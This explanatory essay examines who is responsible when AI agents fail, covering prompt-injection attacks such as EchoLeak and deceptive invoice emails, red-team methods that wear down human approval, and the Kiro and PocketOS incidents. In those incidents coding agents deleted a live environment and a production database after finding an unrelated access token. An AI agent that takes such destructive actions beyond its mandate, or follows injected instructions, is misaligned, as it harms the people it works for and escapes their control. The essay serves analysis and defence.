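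OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues more fully for the comparison. Early injections were blunt commands on web pages. As models learned to ignore these, attackers began to use pretexts, as con artists do. Outside researchers reported an email like this in 2025. It looked like a colleague's routine follow-up about staffing, assured the assistant that it had authority to act, and worked in half of the tests. Software that screens incoming text rarely catches such messages because it would have to detect a lie, often without the context.

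OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie about missing payments or make threats. It gives the worker rules, but it also caps the refunds and uses other systems to flag suspicious messages, so a customer who deceives the worker can steal only a limited amount. OpenAI recommends that companies build the same controls for an agent that they would place on a human in its position.

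In ChatGPT, the company looks for dangerous combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as a stranger's web page that the agent reads. A sink is an action that becomes harmful in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outside address. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

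### The same safeguards, but different blame

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as trust and haste, but only the makers of language models can change the architecture that prompt injection exploits. The article argues that OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users by equating the two, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

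OpenAI's advice to users offers some support for this. The company tells them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow instructions and check its requests for confirmation carefully. Dane Stuckey, its security chief, gave similar advice when Atlas launched, comparing it to the caution people learned about computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, replied that most people never really learned to avoid viruses, and that it is unfair to leave security decisions to them. He approved of the logged-out mode, which removes the danger without requiring vigilance. He was less impressed by a mode meant to pause the agent when the user stops watching it on a sensitive site, and when he tried it on a bank's website, the agent carried on.

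Requests for confirmation are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. During twelve months of tests, Microsoft's red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The record will show that a user who clicked "approve" under those conditions agreed to the action, even though he had no meaningful control over the agent.

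OpenAI's practical answer to the objection is to limit damage by design. The refund cap works even if the worker is gullible and the customer is careless, and Safe Url needs the user's attention only at the last step. The Decoder is right that the weakness is in the model, but it is too optimistic about training people, since phishing still works after many years of staff courses. It also overlooks that if an agent is like an employee, responsibility should move towards whoever acts as its employer. When a swindler deceives a shop's employee, the shop normally bears the loss because it chose, trained and supervised the employee. With an agent, OpenAI does the training while the user assigns the work, so each can describe the other as the employer.

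David C and OpenAI disagree about the label but recommend much the same engineering. Both want firm limits on what a deceived agent can do, and neither relies on detecting every deception. An engineer could follow either of them and give the manufacturer's agent a payment cap and a second signature. But if the engineer did neither and the $40,000 disappeared, the labels would matter. Someone who calls the agent a confused deputy will ask why the manufacturer gave it so much power. Someone who calls the email a scam will start with the criminal, and may see the manufacturer as a victim and the developer as a bystander. (Banks and insurers also treat fraud differently from malfunction.)

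### How often injections succeed

Models have become much harder to deceive since David C and OpenAI made their predictions in December 2025. OpenAI tests its models against indirect injection, the type of attack used on the manufacturer. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

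The choice of model still matters a good deal. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a score for GPT-6 Sol that is lower than that of Astra, another GPT-6 model. If the two tests are equivalent, attacks succeed about fourteen times as often against Sol as against Astra.

Results are worse when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. OpenAI puts the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that this figure was 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September. The two companies'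 models may not have faced the same attacks, so the 8.5% and 2.0% figures are only roughly comparable.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these percentages is the probability that a company will suffer a breach. They depend heavily on who is attacking. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against an older model, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Training on more injection attacks does not necessarily make a model safer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes.

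Willison argued in 2025 that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Astra's score is better than that, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If a criminal's emails were about as good as OpenAI's test attacks, about two in a thousand would work. A manufacturer that caps payments at $500 could tolerate this, but one that lets the agent pay $40,000 on its own probably could not. Known attacks on real victims are still fairly few, but Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP kept injection at the top of its list of risks for language model applications in August.

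The improvement also affects responsibility. In 2025 a deployer could say that every available model was easy to deceive. By late 2026 it could compare published scores, and a deployer that let a weak model make payments would have to explain why.

### EchoLeak and the CVE system

A report of an injection flaw has to reach someone who can repair it. For ordinary software, much of this depends on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit, has run since 1999 with government funding. Each entry has a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number, and identifies the product, the affected versions and the nature of the flaw. Many software makers can issue CVE numbers for their own products. Customers' security teams compare the catalogue with their installed software to find out what they need to update.

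In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an Israeli company, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. It became public that June. Copilot could pick up an attacker's email while answering an employee's unrelated question, so the employee did not have to open the email. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical.

Researchers at Aim Security presented EchoLeak as the first example of an "LLM scope violation", a new class of flaw in which untrusted text leads a model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. Microsoft catalogued it as "AI command injection", which puts it in the same family as SQL injection. The familiar label helped because security teams already knew what to do with a critical injection flaw. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A few years earlier, the flaw might not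 have received a catalogue entry, because Microsoft only began publishing entries for critical cloud flaws that required no customer action in 2024.

But the label also suggests a more complete repair than anyone could make. EchoLeak combined several weaknesses, including ways for Copilot's answers to send data to an outside address. A company can close those routes but cannot patch the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, so researchers may find new ones.

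Similarly, the 99 CVE entries that Microsoft counted in 2025 for Model Context Protocol software are not all prompt injections. One of the most serious, CVE-2025-6514, was a traditional command injection flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote servers. It allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's computer, and the program's maintainers fixed it with an update. An audit of the agent framework OpenClaw found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. An ordinary security team can handle flaws like these without knowing anything about language models.

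The catalogue works less well when the fault is a model's general susceptibility, because there may be no faulty version to name and no corrected version to install. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a different kind of record. An entry from March 2026 lists the result of an automated injection test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that Together AI was running (AVID, 2026). The model passed 253 of 256 trials. AVID classifies the record as a "measurement" and names both the developer and the deployer. Such a record could help a company choose between models, but it does not identify a repair.

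### What bug bounties pay for

Many flaw reports come from outsiders who hope for a reward. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for such reports, and its rules largely determine whether anyone reads a report and, if so, which team.

Google opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, with a standard reward of up to $20,000. It covers theft of sensitive data and "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product change something in a victim's account or home. One of Google's examples is a hidden instruction that makes its home assistant unlock a door. The bounty excludes false or offensive output and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Google asks people to report these through the product's feedback button, so that the teams who train the models can look for patterns across many reports.

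Microsoft's bounty for Copilot also excludes prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them, as well as false statements by the model. In 2025 the researcher Adam Logue showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's emails. Microsoft fixed the flaw but paid him nothing, because its bounty did not cover that version of Copilot. In December 2025 the company announced that critical flaws in any of its online services would qualify by default.

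OpenAI's original bug bounty, from 2023, excluded model safety problems on the ground that they are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. Researchers could report them through a feedback form but were not paid. The company now rewards people who find new injection paths or risks of data exposure. In March 2026 it added a second bounty for safety problems that do not count as conventional vulnerabilities, and staff can pass reports between the two. The safety bounty covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares staff from chasing flukes, but it is badly matched to the threat, because an attack that works one time in ten can still succeed if a criminal sends it to enough people.

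All three companies thus send an injection to a security team if it harms another user, and treat an embarrassing answer as feedback for the people who train the model. This division makes sense for chatbots, which mostly produce text. It suits agents less well because they can do the same damage with or without an attacker.

### Reports that fall between teams

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports unauthorised payments in two separate sections, depending on their cause. A payment counts as a robustness failure, alongside jailbreaks, if the agent followed instructions planted by an outsider, and as an alignment failure, alongside deception, if it misjudged an ambiguous request. In workplace simulations of ambiguous requests, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests. Telling the model when it must ask for approval reduced this to 4.3%. The same instruction reduced the rate for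 GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%.

It makes sense for researchers to separate the two failures, because each may need different training. But a customer who has lost money often cannot tell which one occurred. If he reports a hack and the security team finds no attacker, it may follow its instructions and close the case as a model error. If the safety team has been told to look for dangerous content or deception, it may see only a mistaken payment.

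Reports can also go unresolved when several companies supply parts of a system. EchoLeak was relatively simple because Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the email service and could change either. The manufacturer's agent may combine a model from one company, an email tool from another and payment permissions that the manufacturer set itself. The model's developer can reply that no model resists every injection, and the toolmaker can reply that its software delivered the message correctly. Both can add that they never advised anyone to let an agent pay $40,000 unsupervised. Although each reply is reasonable, the agent could still follow instructions hidden in the next email.

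Microsoft urges red teams to attack whole systems, because tests of a model alone will miss attacks that develop over many steps or pass from one agent to another. It asks security engineers to verify the identity of agents and to check outside components, including their plain-language descriptions, before installing them. Neither recommendation requires anyone to receive reports of failures that no attacker caused.

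Shayne Longpre and colleagues addressed that gap more directly in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard report for AI "flaws", a word they chose to cover both safety and security problems. They also wanted companies to accept a broad range of reports and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and deployer it might concern. CERT began doing something very similar for network emergencies after the Morris worm.

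For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field needs most. The participants ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and a framework for agents' permissions third. Joint plans for responding to incidents came third in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations, but sharing reports and limiting permissions would help deployers regardless of who sold the tools.

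Gekker and colleagues also recommend a common terminology, but it was not among the ten most important priorities. That ranking seems right. The manufacturer, the toolmaker and the developer could keep calling the invoice email a scam, a flaw and a confused deputy, as long as all three received the report and each was held responsible for the part it could change.

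## A deleted cloud system at Amazon: user error or AI error

Amazon is both the developer and the deployer of Kiro, a coding agent its engineers use to make changes to Amazon's cloud services. When a service failed in December 2025 while engineers were using Kiro, nobody had to report the failure to another company, as the manufacturer in the invoice case would. Amazon and some of its employees still disagreed about whether the agent was to blame.

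### Two accounts of the outage

Cost Explorer is a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, what they are spending. In mid-December it stopped working in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption and said that engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make changes. The agent, they said, decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

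Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". Somebody had wrongly set up a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with none. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes a fuller reply, in which the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

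The two accounts agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region, that an engineer was using Kiro at the time, and that Amazon's controls should have prevented the damage. They differ on whether Kiro's choice was a cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot check either account.

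They also disagree about the earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon had therefore denied only that the event affected AWS, which left open whether an AI tool had contributed to two outages.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI failures in the news, listed the outage as an AI incident. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro and describes the result as harm to critical infrastructure, which overstates the importance of a spending dashboard. The entry also repeats the claim of two AWS outages. An AI system wrote it, and the OECD warns that such text does not represent its official views. But the event could belong in an archive even if Kiro did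 not malfunction. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro was at least "implicated" in the AI Incident Database's sense.

### Would any tool have done the same?

Amazon is right that people can break cloud services without AI. In 2017 an authorised AWS engineer, following an established set of instructions, typed a command to remove a few servers from S3, the company's storage service. CloudCheckr's *AWS Outage Takeaways* (2017) quotes Amazon's explanation that he entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed far more servers than he intended. Many websites stopped working, and the failure was much larger than the one in December 2025.

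However, the S3 engineer made a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan. If the account of Kiro is accurate, the agent did what it planned to do, but it was wrong to plan to delete and rebuild a live environment. Engineers often delete a test environment and rebuild it from a script, but in a live system customers lose the service until the rebuilding is finished. An ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written it to do so. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same choice, but would probably have known that customers were using the system.

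The outage happened because Kiro had permission to delete the environment and decided to do so. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion. If Kiro had decided differently, the excessive permission would have done no harm that day, and perhaps nobody would have noticed it. Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused "the same issue" applies to the permission, but we can learn very little from it about how often a person, a script or an agent with that permission would delete a live system.

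If excessive permissions fully explain the outage, the people who manage access are responsible for the fix, and narrower roles should prevent such outages. People and agents with the same excessive permissions should also cause outages about equally often. Amazon could test this with its own records, but it has published no such comparison. If the agent's decision to delete the system also matters, the team that builds Kiro is responsible for part of the fix. It could train the agent to stop before any step it cannot undo, and test it on problems where deletion looks like an easy solution. Narrower roles would still help, but they would not protect the systems an agent needs permission to change.

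The permission also does not explain why Kiro's request for authorisation failed to prevent the outage. Such a request gives a person the chance to stop an agent from doing something its role allows. Someone may have turned the requests off, or approved the deletion without understanding it. Amazon has not said which. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer turned them off, but the design of Kiro contributed if he approved a vague or misleading request.

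Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. A second engineer must now agree before anyone can touch the live system that customers use. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". The rule should guard against mistakes by engineers as well as by AI agents.

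The value of a second person's review depends on what that person sees. A colleague who is asked only whether an engineer needs access has no chance to object to a planned deletion. A similar rule had already failed. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, changes by Kiro normally needed two people's approval, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. Reviewers also skip checks. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

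In March 2026 Amazon published another correction, this time about outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times had reported that AI-written code caused several of them. Amazon replied that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI, and blamed its systems for letting a user's error spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools.

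The old wiki page could have misled an engineer without an AI tool, so Amazon's preference for a familiar label has some basis. But a person who opens the page may see that it is out of date, and a tool that gives only the answer removes that clue. Calling the cause "unrelated to AI" goes too far when bad advice from an AI tool was one of the steps.

An internal Amazon document had described the outages differently. Fortune (2026) reports that the document, prepared for a meeting about the outages, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have learned that it was wrong. If it was right, the engineers at the meeting lost a reason to ask whether separate mistakes had something in common.

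### "Human error" as a finding

AWS advises its customers not to end an incident review at human error. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes Amazon's own post-incident review, which includes a technique called the five whys. Reviewers ask why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until they reach something they can change. In the guide's example, they trace a typing mistake to a missing check in the software, and the missing check to a tool that cannot perform such checks. Whenever reviewers find human error, they should ask why it was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* describes it as a common bad practice to find only human error and add no training or automation to prevent it.

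AWS's response to the S3 outage followed this advice. The company changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and could not take any part of the system below its minimum capacity, which meant that another mistyped command would not take down much of the web.

Amazon's public account of the Kiro outage attributes the failure to a badly configured role, then turns to peer review. That is better than just blaming an engineer, but a reviewer might also ask who configured the role, since it may not have been the engineer who used Kiro, and why that engineer let an agent work alone on a live system. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did. Nobody has shown that this target contributed to the outage, but investigators who start from "user error" are less likely to examine it.

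Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, objects even to the name of Amazon's process. In Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), he argues that people who look for errors will miss unexpected interactions between parts of a system. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights his point that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The excessive role may have been harmless for months while only people used it, then become dangerous when an agent with a tendency to rebuild things used it. Calling the failure either "user error" or "AI error" would leave out part of that interaction.

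The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has studied why blame so often falls on the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system with a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. That person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for behaviour they could only partly control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the available readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error", which in such reports usually means the operator's error. But managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had built the misleading controls.

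The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a closer parallel to Kiro. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that the pilot is then the only part of the system that can have failed, even if hours of automated flight have left him badly prepared. Amazon's defence of Kiro is similar. The agent asks for authorisation by default, so if it acts without effective supervision, the fault lies with whoever was supposed to supervise it.

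Elish's idea fits the Kiro outage only in part. Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, and by blaming its own staff and access controls, it accepted responsibility as an employer. The "user error" label mainly protected Kiro, which Amazon sells to other companies. Elish also expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a publicised accident, before investigators finish their work. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had traced them to faulty software, and the manufacturer got the blame. Amazon had about two months to investigate before the story broke, so its explanation may be well founded, but this is hard to judge without the internal report.

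There is also a good case for holding the operator responsible. A company can inspect an agent's permissions before it starts work, but cannot predict every decision the agent will make. David C's advice to limit the privileges of language models rests on much the same reasoning. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that he would expect anyone using these tools to follow the procedures that already apply to people, including peer review and testing. And if AWS employees considered the outage "entirely foreseeable", Amazon can hardly plead that the agent surprised it. (It has not tried to argue that Kiro acted autonomously and so nobody was responsible, a defence that some laws now bar.)

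This argument is convincing about Amazon as a deployer, which had a duty to control access and failed. It does not settle whether Amazon met its duty as a developer to build an agent that does not delete live systems unless somebody clearly wants it to. A company with both duties can admit that it failed as a deployer without examining whether it also failed as a developer.

### The PocketOS deletion

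Four companies had a part in the loss of a database at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a PocketOS developer was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and while looking for a way to do so, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also let the agent delete live data.

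The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it apologized and listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane presented this response as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can generate a plausible apology whatever led to the deletion. The response does suggest that the agent had been given written rules and that they did not stop it.

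Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and Railway for accepting a destructive command without confirmation. He said "systemic failures" had made the loss inevitable, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). In Railway's blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every token had full powers. He says that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one had the broadest access available, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the same command sent by software took effect immediately.

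Abdelwahab rejects the idea that an agent is just another tool. He argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. It may not grasp the difference between staging and production, and after a mistake it tends to continue where a person would stop and ask for help. He works for the company that carried out the deletion, so he has a reason to emphasise the agent's part. Still, the agent had to find a token that nobody had given it for the task, which is hard to describe as merely a configuration problem.

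Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS knowingly made that decision. But the company was responsible for leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it and for having no recent backup outside Railway, even if Railway's design made those mistakes easier.

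The archives also recorded the event differently. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) focuses on an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the interface that accepted the command as an implicated system. Insurance coverage is just as unsettled. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber policy may not pay out when there is no attacker.

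Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). It also extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software and delayed the deletion of backups. These changes will help whether the next command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. A delay lets customers recover deleted data, but it does not stop an agent from searching for credentials or using them to do something irreversible, such as sending data to a stranger. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published the article.

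The public learned much more about this deletion than about Amazon's, including the exact command and the type of token. One reason is that PocketOS and Railway were separate companies, and each had an interest in correcting the other. The people who knew the equivalent details of Amazon's deletion all worked for Amazon, which was choosing how to label the failure. Although Crane blamed his suppliers and Amazon blamed its user, both concluded that firm access controls must limit what an agent can do. Crane added that written instructions to the model could not be the only protection.

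### Denial and repair

Amazon disputed the role of AI while tightening its controls. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how common different responses to AI incidents are. They collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article. A language model then extracted the reported responses and classified them for 6,893 entries. Depending on the archive, 3.3% to 4.4% of these involved denial or avoidance. Corrective or restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature or suspending a service, appeared in 19.5% to 25.2%, and investigations in 30.1% to 42.8%.

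Denial is probably more common than these figures suggest. A company that stays silent or delays its response rarely prompts an article, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge. Companies also make many repairs out of public view, and the study did not check whether they carried out the ones they announced.

The definition of denial matters even more for a case like Amazon's. Under the study's rules, a company that disputes technical claims while making corrections is not in denial, so Amazon's rebuttal would probably count as a change to access management. But the model that classified the responses was given only the category names, not these rules, so it could have labelled the same rebuttal a denial. Two people who labelled a sample of 300 entries under the same conditions chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them.

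The rate of denial can therefore be low even if many companies reject the claim that AI caused their failures. The study measured denial as a refusal to accept responsibility or to act, and Amazon refused neither when it blamed a user and introduced peer review. To find out how often companies replace a new label with a familiar one, researchers would have to compare public statements with internal reports like the one AWS kept private.

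## A payment the customer never wanted: fraud or authorised spending

How a bank payment is classified usually determines who bears the loss, whereas Amazon could call its outage user error without shifting the cost to anyone else. Under both American and British law, the bank normally refunds a payment the customer did not authorise. If she did authorise it, she bears the loss unless another rule protects her. AI agents make authorisation harder to judge because a customer can authorise an agent to pay for things and the agent can then make a payment she never wanted.

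### What counts as unauthorised in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers whose money moves electronically, and Regulation E contains the detailed rules. They cover debit cards, bank transfers and payment apps, but only for accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

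A consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly she reports it. *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule, sets three levels. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has her card or code, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If a theft appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes between the end of those 60 days and her report. To hold her liable for more than $50, the bank has to show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers.

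*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives examples of how the timing of thefts affects what a card's owner owes. A thief steals a debit card on Monday, and the owner notices at once but does not tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner can owe $500. If the thief takes the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the owner owes $150, because the larger theft fell within the first two days, when the owner's liability was limited to $50.

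A consumer's carelessness does not affect these amounts. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a consumer who writes her PIN on the card keeps the same protection as one who memorises it. A bank also cannot take away the Act's rights by contract. Both rules favour the consumer much more than the law of negligence would.

An important exception applies when a consumer gives someone her card, her code or another means of access. That person's transfers then count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. For example, if a father lends his daughter a debit card for $40 of groceries and she spends $900, he cannot get a refund from the bank. The rule is reasonable from the bank's point of view, since it could not have known what he told her.

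### Phishing and tricked payments

The exception does not apply to a consumer who gives up a password because of a lie. Suppose a criminal phones two customers of the same bank and tells each that he works in its fraud department. One customer reads out a login code, and the criminal uses it to send himself $900. The CFPB treats this transfer as unauthorised, because a consumer tricked into sharing a code has not "furnished" it. The other customer follows the criminal's instructions and sends $900 herself, to an account he says is safe. She started the transfer, so it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised one. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a guide for bank staff, says that such a payment is authorised whether the customer was "tricked or not".

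So the first customer loses at most $50 if she reports the theft promptly, and the second may lose all $900, although the criminal told them both the same lie. Some banks and payment apps refund certain scams voluntarily. A bank can often see that a large payment to a new recipient is unusual, and another bank holds the account where the criminal receives the money. The usual defence of treating the two customers differently, that banks control how they recognise their customers but cannot know why a customer wants to pay somebody, is therefore only partly true.

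The CFPB's 2021 answers on phishing were still on its website in June 2026, but they are guidance and do not bind courts. The bureau has retreated on related questions. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal to extend the Act to payments with stablecoins and some reward points (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It also moved to withdraw the position it had taken in New York's lawsuit against Citibank, that the Act might cover some wire transfers, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Reverses Course, Withdrawing “Unprecedented” EFTA Interpretation*. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions. Consumers can still sue their banks under the Act, but they can expect less help from the bureau than in 2021.

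### Britain's mandatory refunds

British law starts from the same distinction. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day. It may deduct up to £35 in some cases, and it can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. Deceiving a customer into sending the money herself is known in Britain as authorised push payment fraud. Until 2024, refunds for this kind of fraud depended largely on a voluntary code that some banks had signed.

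Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund these victims too, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay and may deduct £100 from the refund. It then recovers half of what it paid from the bank that received the money. It can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules protect consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, but they apply only to transfers between British accounts and not to card payments.

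The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it a few weeks before the scheme started, after the industry objected. It estimated that more than 99% of claims would still fall under the new limit. Its early figures showed that banks returned nearly nine-tenths of eligible losses, compared with about two-thirds in 2023. The effect on crime is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 186,000 cases in 2024, a fifth fewer than the year before, but losses fell only 2%, to £451 million. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again while losses rose by 12%. These totals include frauds outside the scheme, but they don't support the fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and so increase the number of scams.

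Splitting the cost between the two banks gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, an incentive mostly missing from American law. It also makes the word "authorised" much less important for human victims. But the British rules apply only if the criminal deceived or manipulated the consumer, a condition that could matter for agents.

### A $900 loss in three versions

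Suppose a woman gives an AI agent access to her bank account so that it can shop for her, and she loses $900. In one version, a thief steals her password and sends himself the money. In another, hidden instructions on a web page (a prompt injection) cause the agent to pay a criminal. In the third, she asks the agent to find her a good laptop, wanting only advice, and it buys one.

| What happened | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | Britain |
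|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the password | She pays up to $50 if she reports it promptly, and the bank pays the rest | She pays up to $50, and the issuer or merchant pays the rest | The bank refunds her, less up to £35 |
| A web page manipulated the agent | Disputed: she pays up to $50 or all $900 | Disputed, but she can contest the charge if she receives nothing | Disputed: for a bank transfer, she may get a refund less up to £100 |
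| The agent misread the request | She pays $900 | She pays $900, unless she can dispute the purchase with the merchant | She pays, but can usually cancel an online purchase |

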